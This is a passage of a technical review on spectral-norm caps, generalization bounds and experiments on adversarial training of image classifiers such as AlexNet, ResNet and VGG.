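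### Other attacks, residual networks and later bounds

The lemma requires only that the perturbed input have limited length. If an attacker can replace $x$ with any input from some set, $B+\varepsilon$ becomes the length of the longest input that the attacker can produce. An attack that only rearranges pixels, such as rotating the image by 90 degrees, leaves the length unchanged, so the robust bound has the same penalty as the ordinary one for the same $\Phi$ and $\gamma$.

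For attacks of size $\varepsilon$ in an $\ell_p$ norm, with clean inputs of $\ell_p$ norm at most $B_p$, the factor is $\max(1,D^{1/2-1/p})\,(B_p+\varepsilon)$. Under $\ell_\infty$ this is the same factor as in the Rademacher bound for deep networks, about 57.2 for $\varepsilon=8/255$ and pixel values between 0 and 1. If the attack must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbed image is at most 55.4, the same maximum as for a clean image, so the explicit difference between the adversarial and standard bounds disappears.

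Xiao and colleagues also treat a simplified ResNet, in which each layer adds its input to its output. The spectral complexity becomes

$$\Phi_{\text{ResNet}}=\prod_{i=1}^L(\|W_i\|_2+1)^2\ \sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(\|W_i\|_2+1)^2} .$$

Because of the added 1, a spectral cap that suits a plain network may be far too loose for a residual one. With ten layers and a cap of $\beta=1$, the product of squares can reach about a million in a residual network but cannot exceed 1 in a plain one. A cap of 0.1 lowers the residual network's maximum to about 6.7. The proof is also less complete for residual networks, because their layers do not allow scale to be moved from one to another. The argument needs a separate noise level and grid for each layer, much as Farnia and colleagues use for smooth activations, and this should add only a logarithmic term.

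The lemma only needs a limit on the change at each input separately, so improvements to the ordinary proof should carry over to robust margins. For example, the directional noise of Yi and colleagues should carry over if their condition on the noise holds for all inputs up to length $B+\varepsilon$. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) later used a different kind of proof, based on Rademacher complexity, to bound the robust generalization gap of deep networks in terms of the layers' spectral norms and the sums of their absolute weights. Its bound also replaces the magnitude of the clean examples with that of the adversarial ones.

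Other theorists have applied the argument to different problems. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (2024) covers networks whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules or social networks, and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats a broader family of them. The key step is again to bound how much the robust margin changes when the weights change. For ordinary ReLU networks, *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) bounds the robust error of the worst class instead of the average over classes. One part of that bound depends on which classes the network confuses under attack, and another is of the kind that spectral normalization is meant to reduce.

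### Where the larger gap can come from

In the bounds of Farnia and colleagues, the attack multiplies $\Phi$ by a factor that can reach the thousands, which would make robust generalization hard even for a network with modest weights. Xiao and colleagues prove a bound without this factor, for a stronger attacker and under fewer assumptions. They conclude that the factor comes from the earlier method of proof and does not explain the robust generalization gap.

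With that factor gone, the robust and ordinary bounds can differ only through $\varepsilon$, $\Phi$ and $\gamma$. Farnia and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 5% of the average input length, which is 2.44 for their CIFAR-10 inputs. An attack of 5% of $B$ raises the penalty by only 5%. If the gap grew in proportion to the penalty, which no theorem guarantees, the roughly tenfold larger gap on CIFAR-10 would require $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ to be almost ten times larger after adversarial training. In a ten-layer network with unchanged margins, a 26% increase in every layer's spectral norm would be enough.

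Smaller margins could have the same effect. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ lowers a margin by at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$, and the largest margin the network can have is $\sqrt2\,B\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$. An attack of length $0.05B$ can therefore remove at most 5% of the largest possible margin. This would barely change margins near that maximum, but it can eliminate margins below 5% of it.

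Xiao and colleagues report larger values of the bound for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The difference could come from larger norms or smaller margins, and the bound gives no way to separate the two.

Their theorem also changes the case for spectral normalization. In the older bounds, capping the spectral norms reduces a factor that appears only under attack, so it should help adversarial training in particular. In the newer bound, a cap affects the same $\Phi$ as in ordinary training, so it should help adversarial training more only to the extent that adversarial training increases $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$. Training both kinds of network with and without a cap would test this.

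## Experiments that add spectral normalization to adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues published their theorems in 2018 along with a comparison of networks with and without a cap on the spectral norm, tested on clean and attacked images. This still appears to be the broadest test of spectral normalization in adversarial training. The results depend on the method used to cap the norm, because the usual shortcut for convolutional layers does not cap their spectral norm.

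### Estimating and capping a spectral norm

To cap a layer, the training program needs the layer's spectral norm at every update. Computing all the singular values each time would be slow. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, estimated only the largest one, by power iteration. (Their aim was to stabilize the training of image generators, not to resist attacks.) For a weight matrix $W$, power iteration starts from a random vector $u$ and repeats two steps:

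$$v\leftarrow\frac{Wu}{\|Wu\|_2},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|_2},\qquad\text{and then}\quad \hat\sigma=v^\top W u .$$

Each round turns $u$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. If $W$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and $u$ starts with equal weight on both axes, then after one round $u$ points along $(9,1)$ and the estimate is 2.86. After two rounds, $u$ points along $(81,1)$ and the estimate is 2.998. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so a cap based on it can be slightly too loose. For example, dividing this matrix by 2.86 leaves a spectral norm of 1.05 instead of 1.

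During training, one round per update is enough. Each gradient step changes the weights only a little, so reusing $u$ from the previous update lets the estimate track the matrix as it changes.

The matrix $W$ of a convolutional layer is too large to write down. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels, applied to a $32\times32$ image, has a $65{,}536\times65{,}536$ matrix with more than four billion entries, although its $3\times3$ kernel has only 36,864 weights. Power iteration uses only the products of $W$ and $W^\top$ with vectors, so Farnia and colleagues compute $Wu$ by running the convolution on an image-shaped $u$. They compute $W^\top v$ by running the transposed convolution, which uses the same weights to send each output value back to the input pixels that produced it. Deep learning libraries include both operations, for any stride and padding. An exact method by Sedghi,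 Gupta and Long, also from 2018, finds all singular values of a convolution but requires a stride of 1.

With the estimate in hand, Miyato and colleagues divide every weight matrix by it, so that each layer has a spectral norm of 1. Farnia and colleagues use a looser rule:

$$W_{\text{SN}}=\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \hat\sigma/\beta)} .$$

With $\beta=1.6$, a layer with spectral norm 1.2 keeps its weights, while a layer with spectral norm 4 has all its weights multiplied by 0.4. They report that this version trains faster on classification tasks than one that forces every layer's spectral norm to exactly $\beta$.

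Researchers have since looked for estimates that take less computation or don't underestimate the norm. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) prove in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* that a layer's spectral norm is at most a constant times the spectral norm of its four-dimensional kernel, treated as a tensor. The bound does not depend on the image size. Capping it also keeps the layer's true norm under the cap, which power iteration cannot guarantee because it tends to underestimate the norm.

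### Why capping the kernel does not cap the layer

Miyato and colleagues avoid the large matrix differently, by reshaping the kernel into a much smaller matrix and normalizing that. Each row contains all the weights that feed one output channel. The smaller matrix's spectral norm limits how strongly one output position can respond to its input patch. It does not account for the overlap between neighbouring patches, which makes each input pixel contribute to several output positions.

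A single-channel $3\times3$ kernel whose nine weights are all $1/3$ has a spectral norm of 1 when reshaped into a matrix, because the matrix is a single row of Euclidean length 1. But the convolution triples every pixel away from the border of an image of uniform brightness. On a $32\times32$ image padded with zeros, the spectral norm of the layer is 2.98.

For a $k\times k$ kernel with stride 1, each pixel belongs to at most $k^2$ patches, so the layer's norm is at most $k$ times that of the reshaped kernel. The two norms are equal when the kernel has a single nonzero weight. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that stride and padding affect the result, and say it differs only by a fixed constant. But the factor depends on the weights, so it can change during training and differ between layers.

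Farnia and colleagues measured the effect on a version of AlexNet with two convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 against PGM with a target spectral norm of $\beta=1.60$. When they capped the convolutions themselves, both layers ended with a spectral norm of 1.60. When they capped only the reshaped kernels, the kernels ended at 1.60, but the layers had spectral norms of 7.72 and 7.45, or 4.8 and 4.7 times the target. The product of the two layers' norms was 22 times the intended value.

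The network with the looser cap fitted its training set completely and reached 55% robust accuracy on the validation set. The network with the proper cap reached 92% on the training set and 60% on the validation set. This comparison somewhat favours the proper cap, because Farnia and colleagues had chosen 1.60 as the best value for it. A smaller target for the kernels might have eliminated the difference. When only the kernel is capped, a value of $\beta$ means something different for each layer, so nobody can compare it with the $\beta$ in a theorem.

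### Why the cap has to act during training

Rescaling the weight matrices of a trained ReLU network without biases to cap their spectral norms does not change its accuracy against the worst perturbation. The rescaling divides every class score by the same number, so every prediction stays the same. For example, if the network has ten layers of spectral norm 2, halving every matrix reduces the product of the norms from 1,024 to 1, but it also divides every class score by 1,024, on clean and perturbed images alike.

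The accuracy measured with a particular attack might change slightly, even though the set of images that some perturbation can make the model misclassify is the same. The cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so PGD may move in a different direction and succeed on different images.

For networks with biases, rescaling the weights leaves the predictions unchanged only if each bias is also divided by the product of the factors for its own layer and all earlier layers. The argument fails for residual networks because dividing a layer's weights does not scale down the shortcut around it.

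The cap matters during training because larger scores reduce the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one leads the other nine, which are tied, by a margin of 2. The cross-entropy loss on this image is 0.80. Multiplying all the scores by five leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the loss to 0.0004. An uncapped network can do this by growing its weights, after which the image hardly influences training. A capped network can't scale its scores as far, so the image keeps contributing to the gradient until its margin is large relative to the allowed norms. This leads training towards a different function, as the bounds require.

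The gradient shows the same effect. The network computes with $W_{\text{SN}}$, but gradient descent updates the underlying matrix $W$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{\text{SN}}$, and let $v$ and $u$ be the vectors from power iteration after it has converged. While the layer is above the cap and backpropagation passes through the division, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

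$$\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\Big(G-\lambda\,v u^\top\Big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\langle G,W\rangle}{\sigma},$$

where $\langle G,W\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Miyato and colleagues derived this formula for $\beta=1$. Its inner product with $W$ is zero, so a small update cannot lower the loss by merely scaling the layer up. Whenever scaling up would have lowered the loss, the term $\lambda vu^\top$ instead pulls the layer back along the direction it already stretches most. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the normalization keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

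This also distinguishes spectral normalization from a spectral penalty, which adds the spectral norm of the weights to the loss. A penalty discourages large norms but sets no upper limit, and its gradient depends only on the weights, whereas the correction $\lambda$ also depends on the training images through $G$.

### The experiments of Farnia and colleagues

Farnia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 512 units, and four convolutional networks: AlexNet, a ResNet, Inception, which applies filters of several sizes in parallel, and a small network for MNIST. Some networks used ELU instead of ReLU because the paper's theorems do not cover ReLU, and the results for the two were similar.

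They trained these networks on clean images and against FGM, PGM or WRM. Most attacks used the $\ell_2$ norm, with a size of 5% of the average $\ell_2$ norm of the images, but four of the CIFAR-10 runs used $\ell_\infty$. They trained each of the 42 resulting combinations of data, network and training method with and without spectral normalization. For every combination they tried four to six values of $\beta$ and kept the one with the best accuracy on 500 validation images. None of these networks used weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, because the theory does not motivate them.

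With spectral normalization, test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and stayed the same in the other 11. It rose in 27 of the 32 combinations with adversarial training. The following table shows a selection of the CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, measured on clean images in the two rows with ordinary training and on attacked images in the others.

| Network | Training | Training accuracy without → with cap | Test accuracy without → with cap | Gap without → with cap |
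|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ordinary | 100 → 100 | 79 → 79 | 21 → 21 |
| AlexNet | FGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 100 → 67 | 51 → 56 | 49 → 11 |
| AlexNet | PGM, $\ell_2$ | 99 → 92 | 50 → 62 | 49 → 30 |
| Inception | PGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 → 62 | 48 → 56 | 50 → 6 |
| Inception | PGM, $\ell_2$ | 99 → 100 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 42 |
| ResNet | ordinary | 100 → 100 | 80 → 83 | 20 → 17 |
| ResNet | PGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 → 72 | 44 → 53 | 54 → 19 |
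| ResNet | PGM, $\ell_2$ | 99 → 100 | 49 → 55 | 50 → 45 |

The cap helped adversarial training much more than ordinary training. Across the 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 combinations, robust test accuracy rose by 8.0 points on average. Across the six with ordinary training, clean test accuracy rose by 2.2 points, and most of that came from the fully connected networks. This is what the newer PAC-Bayesian bound predicts if adversarial training increases the ratio of norms to margins. It is also what any regularizer would produce if adversarial training simply overfits more, so the comparison alone does not confirm the bound. (Farnia and colleagues also measured the normalized margins, which are more direct evidence.)

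The type of attack made less difference to test accuracy than the theory suggests, given that the spectral norm suits $\ell_2$ attacks better than $\ell_\infty$ ones. In four pairs of CIFAR-10 runs that differ only in the norm of the attack, capping the spectral norm raised robust test accuracy by an average of 8.0 points under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Training accuracy fell by an average of 27 points under $\ell_\infty$ but only 2.5 under $\ell_2$. Four pairs are a small sample, but they suggest that the benefit does not depend on matching the cap to the geometry of the attack.

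### A narrower gap is not the same as better robustness

In these experiments, spectral normalization narrowed the robust generalization gap partly by raising test accuracy and partly by lowering training accuracy. For Inception under $\ell_\infty$ PGM, the gap fell from 50 points to 6. The network could no longer fit the attacked training images, so training accuracy fell by 36 points, while accuracy on attacked test images rose by 8. For the ResNet under $\ell_2$ PGM, training accuracy rose from 99% to 100% and test accuracy rose by 6 points, so the gap shrank by 5.

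Over all 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 combinations, the average generalization gap fell from 41.6 points to 23.0. Higher test accuracy accounts for 8.0 points of this reduction and lower training accuracy for the other 10.7, so the change in the gap is more than twice the improvement in test accuracy.

The reduction in the gap is also a poor measure of how much robustness improved. Under $\ell_\infty$ FGM, AlexNet's gap narrowed by 38 points and its test accuracy rose by 5. Under $\ell_2$ PGM, the gap narrowed by only 19 points, but test accuracy rose by 12.

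In one case, the generalization gap grew while robustness improved. Without a cap on the spectral norm, the network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST against FGM, had 88% accuracy on both the training and the test set. With the cap, it reached 100% on the training set and 96% on the test set. Here the cap must have made the training problem easier to solve, an effect that a generalization bound does not describe.

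### Random labels

To test whether the cap limits memorization, Farnia and colleagues retrained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing each image. Adversarial training with FGM, PGM or WRM alone barely slowed memorization. The cap made both the random and the true labels much harder to fit. At well-chosen values of $\beta$, the capped network fit the random labels poorly but did as well as or better than the uncapped network on new images with true labels.

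This agrees with the law of robustness and shows that a cap can be strong enough to prevent memorization and still allow useful learning. But CIFAR-10's original labels are mostly correct, so a network trained on them may generalize badly under attack without memorizing any wrong labels.

### Other regularizers and the running time

If spectral normalization works mainly by limiting overfitting, common regularizers should help too. Farnia and colleagues compared them for one case, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 against PGM:

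| Regularizer | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% | 52 points |
| Dropout, rate 0.8 | 99% | 52% | 47 points |
| Batch normalization | 100% | 54% | 46 points |
| Weight decay, $5\times10^{-4}$ | 84% | 55% | 29 points |
| Spectral normalization | 92% | 60% | 32 points |

Every regularizer improved robust validation accuracy, and spectral normalization improved it most, by 12 points. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, produced the smallest generalization gap and improved accuracy by 7 points without directly controlling the spectral norm of any layer.

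The comparison was uneven because Farnia and colleagues tuned $\beta$ over several values but apparently tried only one setting of each alternative. The effect of weight decay depends heavily on its strength. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, a 2020 study of adversarial training, tested many strengths and got its best result, a robust test error of 55.2%, at $5\times10^{-3}$, ten times the strength Farnia and colleagues used. The two studies trained different networks, so the best value for AlexNet could be different, but a single setting is weak evidence of what weight decay can do. Even the tuned weight decay did not match stopping training early, which Farnia and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

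The 5-point lead over weight decay may also be partly due to chance. If the validation accuracies come from the same 500 images on which Farnia and colleagues chose $\beta$, each has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

Spectral normalization adds little to the running time of adversarial training, because the program estimates the norms once per weight update, while the attack needs many passes through the network. Over 40 epochs of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it increased the running time of ordinary training by 24% (from 229 to 283 seconds) but that of PGM training by only 5% (from 2,917 to 3,077 seconds). For the ResNet, the increases were 73% and 10%. Estimating the norm of the whole convolution instead of the reshaped kernel changed the running time by between $-2$% and $+11$%. Inception trained against PGM ran about 40% faster with spectral normalization,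 but the method only adds computation, so something else, such as a different load on the machine, probably explains the difference.

### How far the results carry

None of the 42 combinations got worse, but this is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because tuning could turn it off when it did not help. The candidate values of $\beta$ included infinity, which means no cap, and this value won on the validation set in three of the ordinary training runs. Five of the 31 improvements are only one point, which could be noise because the results have no error bars. The gains on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are much larger and appear with several architectures.

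A bigger concern is that the uncapped baseline networks had no regularization. Even with clean images, the best of them reached 85% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for the wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues. Almost any regularizer is likely to help an unregularized network that has memorized its training set. The experiments show that a spectral cap is a good regularizer for such networks, but not how much it adds to a modern training recipe that already includes weight decay, normalization layers and early stopping.

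The attacks were also weak by current standards. Nine of the 32 adversarially trained combinations were trained with the one-step FGM, and the table reports test accuracy against the attack used in training. Accuracy against a one-step attack can greatly overstate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on fast adversarial training, tested a wide ResNet trained with plain one-step FGSM at $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255. The network classified 84.89% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under AutoAttack. Farnia and colleagues did test AlexNet against several attacks. They found that the cap alone made the network more robust, adversarial training alone helped more, and the two together helped most.

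PGM with 15 steps is a much better test, but it also overstates robustness. In the same 2025 paper, the best one-step method at 8/255 had 51.31% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack is harder to withstand because it checks its own convergence and combines diverse attacks. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one, Square Attack, works without gradients.

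The reliability of the attack matters particularly for spectral normalization because capping the layers' spectral norms changes the scale of the network's scores. PGD's gradients can become unreliable when scores are very large, as they often are in uncapped networks. This would make the uncapped baseline look too robust and hide part of the cap's benefit. AutoAttack would allow a fairer comparison because one of its PGD versions uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant. However, AutoAttack appeared only in 2020.

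### Later trials

Few later experiments limit spectral norms during adversarial training, and none appears to have repeated Farnia and colleagues' comparison on a modern convolutional network with tuned regularizers, evaluated with AutoAttack. The closest experiments measure something slightly different.

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 against ten-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD with perturbation sizes of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. In some runs they also rescaled every weight matrix to a set spectral norm at the end of each epoch. The norms could grow between rescalings, so this constrained them less tightly than rescaling after every update would.

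Wen and colleagues measured the generalization gap in clean accuracy. Without a spectral-norm cap, this gap grew slightly with the strength of the attack used in training, from 10.65 points at 4/255 to 11.08 at 16/255. As they tightened the cap, the trend gradually reversed, and stronger attacks gave smaller gaps. They attribute the original increase to the network being large enough to fit its training images with tiny margins, and conclude that the cap prevents this overfitting. Their result supports the view that a cap limits memorization under adversarial training, but it gives no evidence about the gap in robust accuracy.

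Several groups tested caps without adversarial training, which shows what the cap does by itself. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with singular value clipping, which lowers only the singular values above the cap. All four had essentially zero robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255, with or without clipping.

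At the smaller perturbation size of 1/255, moderate caps sometimes helped and tight ones often hurt. An 18-layer ResNet had 37.0% robust accuracy without a cap, 43.2% with a cap of 1.5, and 35.2% with a cap of 0.5. In VGG-11, an older network, every cap reduced robust accuracy, from 60.2% without a cap to 48.8% at 0.5. Clean accuracy generally improved in the other three networks. Liang and Huang also ran AutoAttack on an existing model whose layers are built to have a spectral norm of at most 1. It had 8.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained models of the time, and its clean accuracy was only 72.2%.

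These results show that a cap does not replace adversarial training at the attack sizes that matter in practice, even though Farnia and colleagues found that a cap alone makes AlexNet more robust. Liang and Huang suggest that a tight cap can make it harder for a network to be flat around the training images, because the network must use its limited slope to separate the classes. Their experiments do not show whether the same conflict arises when the training objective also rewards that flatness.

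Penalizing the spectral norms of the weight matrices may do even less than capping them. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that adversarial training significantly dampened the singular values of the trained networks. A penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices had almost no effect compared with ordinary training, even when those norms were estimated with ten rounds of power iteration instead of one. But a penalty that depended on the training data dampened the singular values much as adversarial training did. Robustness may therefore depend on how the layers act together on actual images, which a separate limit on each matrix controls only indirectly.

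Normalization layers add to the problem in modern convolutional networks because they can undo a cap on the weights of the layer before them. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) reports that clipping a convolutional layer to smaller values increased the spectral norm of the batch normalization layer that followed it. Removing batch normalization is not always possible, since one architecture in the paper could not be trained without it under the default settings, even with clipping. Farnia and colleagues avoided the problem by using no batch normalization, which is one reason their results may not carry over to networks that rely on it.

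The closest recent test is *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which studies vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and combine information between them by self-attention. *SpecFormer* adds a penalty $\lambda\,\sigma_{\max}^2(W)$ to the training loss for each of the three weight matrices in every attention layer, and estimates the largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ by power iteration. In self-attention, the input determines how strongly each patch influences the others, so the output contains products of the input with itself and has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The product bound for layered networks therefore does not apply.

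Hu and colleagues instead bound how fast the output can change within a small distance $r$ of a given input. With $N$ patches, input matrix $X_0$ and the query, key and value matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, the bound is

$$N(N+1)\,\big(\|X_0\|_F+r\big)^2\,\|W^V\|_2\,\big(\|W^Q\|_2\|W^K\|_2+1\big).$$

The penalty reduces the spectral norms in this expression but not the other factors, and $N(N+1)$ alone is 4,160 for 64 patches. As with the bounds for ordinary networks, the formula is much more useful for justifying what to penalize than for predicting the result.

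On CIFAR, ImageNet and a subset of ImageNet, the method outperformed the best competing methods under adversarial training by 1.26 points against PGD and 0.50 points against AutoAttack. Without adversarial training, it led by 3.49 and 2.36 points. Clean accuracy improved by 2 to 3 points on average in both settings. Because these leads are over other methods rather than over the same network without the penalty, they cannot be compared directly with the 8-point average on CIFAR-10 in Farnia and colleagues' experiments. Still, a half-point lead against AutoAttack gives little reason to expect that a spectral penalty will greatly improve adversarially trained transformers.

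## Weight norms and the size of the gap in trained networks

For networks of practical size, the spectral bounds are far above 1, so they are useful only if the quantity inside them, $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$, correlates with the measured gap. It mostly does in small comparisons between ordinary and adversarial training, but in the largest study so far, of more than a thousand networks, the spectral norms predict almost nothing.

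### Computed bounds for VGG-19

Xiao and colleagues evaluated their 2023 bound on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, after adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten). They evaluated the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues on the same network after ordinary training. The gaps below are in percentage points, and the ratios compare adversarial with ordinary training.

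| Data set | Gap, ordinary | Gap, adversarial | Ratio of gaps | Bound, ordinary | Bound, adversarial | Ratio of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13 | 9.67 | 8.6 | $1.33\times10^4$ | $3.23\times10^4$ | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21 | 51.41 | 5.6 | $1.34\times10^9$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61 | 78.82 | 3.3 | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ | 49 |

On each data set, the adversarially trained network has the larger gap and the larger bound. Within each kind of training, the bound also ranks the three data sets correctly by gap. Across all six networks, it orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. It wrongly ranks ordinary training on CIFAR-100 above adversarial training on CIFAR-10, even though the latter's gap is more than twice as large. It also wrongly ranks ordinary training on CIFAR-10 above adversarial training on MNIST.

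The bound does not match the size of the generalization gap. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the gap under ordinary training grows 8-fold, while the bound grows 100,000-fold. Adversarial training increases the gap by the largest factor on MNIST, where it increases the bound by the smallest factor. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the gap cannot exceed 100 percentage points, and it is already 79 for the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100.

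The bound exaggerates differences because it multiplies the layers' norms. In a 19-layer network, a 22% increase in every spectral norm would alone produce the 45-fold increase on CIFAR-10. The attack size $\varepsilon$ adds only a few percent.

All six values are vacuous as guarantees. With the same weights and margins, the bound for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would fall below 1 only with about $2\times10^{26}$ training images. Xiao and colleagues give no value for the older bound of Farnia and colleagues. That bound requires a lower limit on the loss gradient, which Xiao and colleagues consider hard to verify.

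### Norms and margins measured separately

Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the norms and the margins separately on 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers. They trained each network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, either on clean images or against 20-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD of size 8/255, and tested it against 40-step PGD. They defined the margin $\gamma$ as the 5th percentile of the margins over the training images. For adversarially trained networks, they first attacked those images with PGD.

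Adversarial training gave smaller margins and larger products of Frobenius norms. Only a modest part of the poorer generalization was attributed to the margins. The products of the row norms $\|W_i\|_{1,\infty}$, the theoretically preferred norms for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, were also much larger after adversarial training.

Xiao and colleagues then split each Rademacher bound into two factors. One factor, $C$, contains everything fixed before training: the number of samples, the depth, the width, the input norm and the attack size. The other, $W=\prod_i\|W_i\|_F/\gamma$, depends on the trained network. They compare four gaps for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10:

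| Training | Gap on clean images | Gap under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45 points | 0 points |
| Adversarial | 26.34 points | 58.90 points |

The gap of zero is degenerate because the ordinarily trained network misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and the test set. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase from 10.45 to 26.34 points to the larger $W$ of the adversarially trained network, and the increase from there to 58.90 points to the larger $C$ of the adversarial bound.

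The evidence for $W$ is reasonable because both gaps are measured on clean images, so the attack can affect the comparison only through the trained network. The evidence for $C$ is much weaker, since the two bounds are also proved by different methods. For 19 layers of width 512, the adversarial $C$ is roughly 900 times the ordinary one, but the gap grows only 2.2-fold. The comparison also uses the same $W$ for clean and attacked images, although the margins on clean images are at least as large as the worst-case margins. The gap under PGD may be larger simply because the same weights leave smaller margins on attacked images.

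They also varied the strength of weight decay during adversarial training. Stronger weight decay lowered the product of norms and raised the training error, and the gap was smallest for strengths between $3\times10^{-3}$ and $7\times10^{-3}$. At $9\times10^{-3}$, training and test error both reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, so a narrow gap may mean that the network has learned nothing. The lowest product of norms they report for adversarial training, $6.01\times10^{12}$, is still about three times the $1.90\times10^{12}$ of ordinary training, though a difference of 6% per layer is enough to produce that factor.

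Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training produces larger norms because networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked training images. They suggest that the resulting large-norm solutions then generalize badly, but say that testing this explanation properly would take much larger experiments.

### Normalized margins under a spectral cap

Farnia and colleagues compared the margins of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization. Without spectral normalization, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, as Bartlett and colleagues had found, and only normalizing the margins separated them. With spectral normalization, the raw margins already differed.

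The cap also made the normalization factor much smaller and the normalized margins larger. Farnia and colleagues report that this tightened the bound by a factor of $10^2$ for ordinary training and $10^5$ for training against FGM or PGM. Part of the $10^5$ comes from the attack factor in their theorems, which the 2023 proof by Xiao and colleagues showed to be unnecessary.

The measured gaps changed far less than the bounds. Under $\ell_2$ PGM the gap shrank by about 40%, and for ordinary training it did not change, although the bound became a hundred times tighter. Tuning may have disabled the cap in the ordinary run, in which case the unchanged gap and the tighter bound come from different networks. These experiments therefore support the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but again not its size.

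### Rankings across 1,344 networks

All of these comparisons involve few training recipes. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, combining three architectures (an 18-layer ResNet and two wide ResNets) with ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training. They also varied the number of attack steps, the optimizer, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The robust generalization gaps under ten-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD of size 8/255 ranged from 0 to 70 points.

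For each candidate measure, Kim and colleagues computed Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ with the gap, which compares every pair of networks. $\tau$ is 1 if the network with the larger measure has the larger gap in every pair, $-1$ if it does in none, and 0 if the measure does no better than chance. They also computed $\tau$ separately for each architecture or each training method and averaged the results.

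| Measure | All networks | Within one architecture | Within one training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | – | −0.02 |

The product of spectral norms is useless for predicting the gap, ranking only about 43% of pairs correctly over all networks. The product of Frobenius norms does better, especially among networks of the same architecture, and Kim and colleagues conclude that norm-based measures need a fixed architecture to work. The best of the norms is the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and sums the products over all paths.

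Other comparisons in the study change one training choice at a time. When only the number of attack steps changes, from one to ten, the product of Frobenius norms moves in the same direction as the gap in about 81% of the pairs, and the product of spectral norms does so in about 56%. For some other choices, the correlations are close to zero, and every measure varies widely from one setting to the next.

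This does not quite refute the spectral bounds, because the study apparently ranks the product of norms without dividing it by the margin, while the theory makes a claim only about the ratio. The networks are also ResNets, which normally contain batch normalization. If a batch normalization layer follows a convolution, multiplying the convolution's weights by ten does not change the network's predictions, but it makes the product of norms ten times larger. But both problems also affect the Frobenius norms, which still predict the gap better, so these problems cannot fully explain why the spectral norms do so badly.

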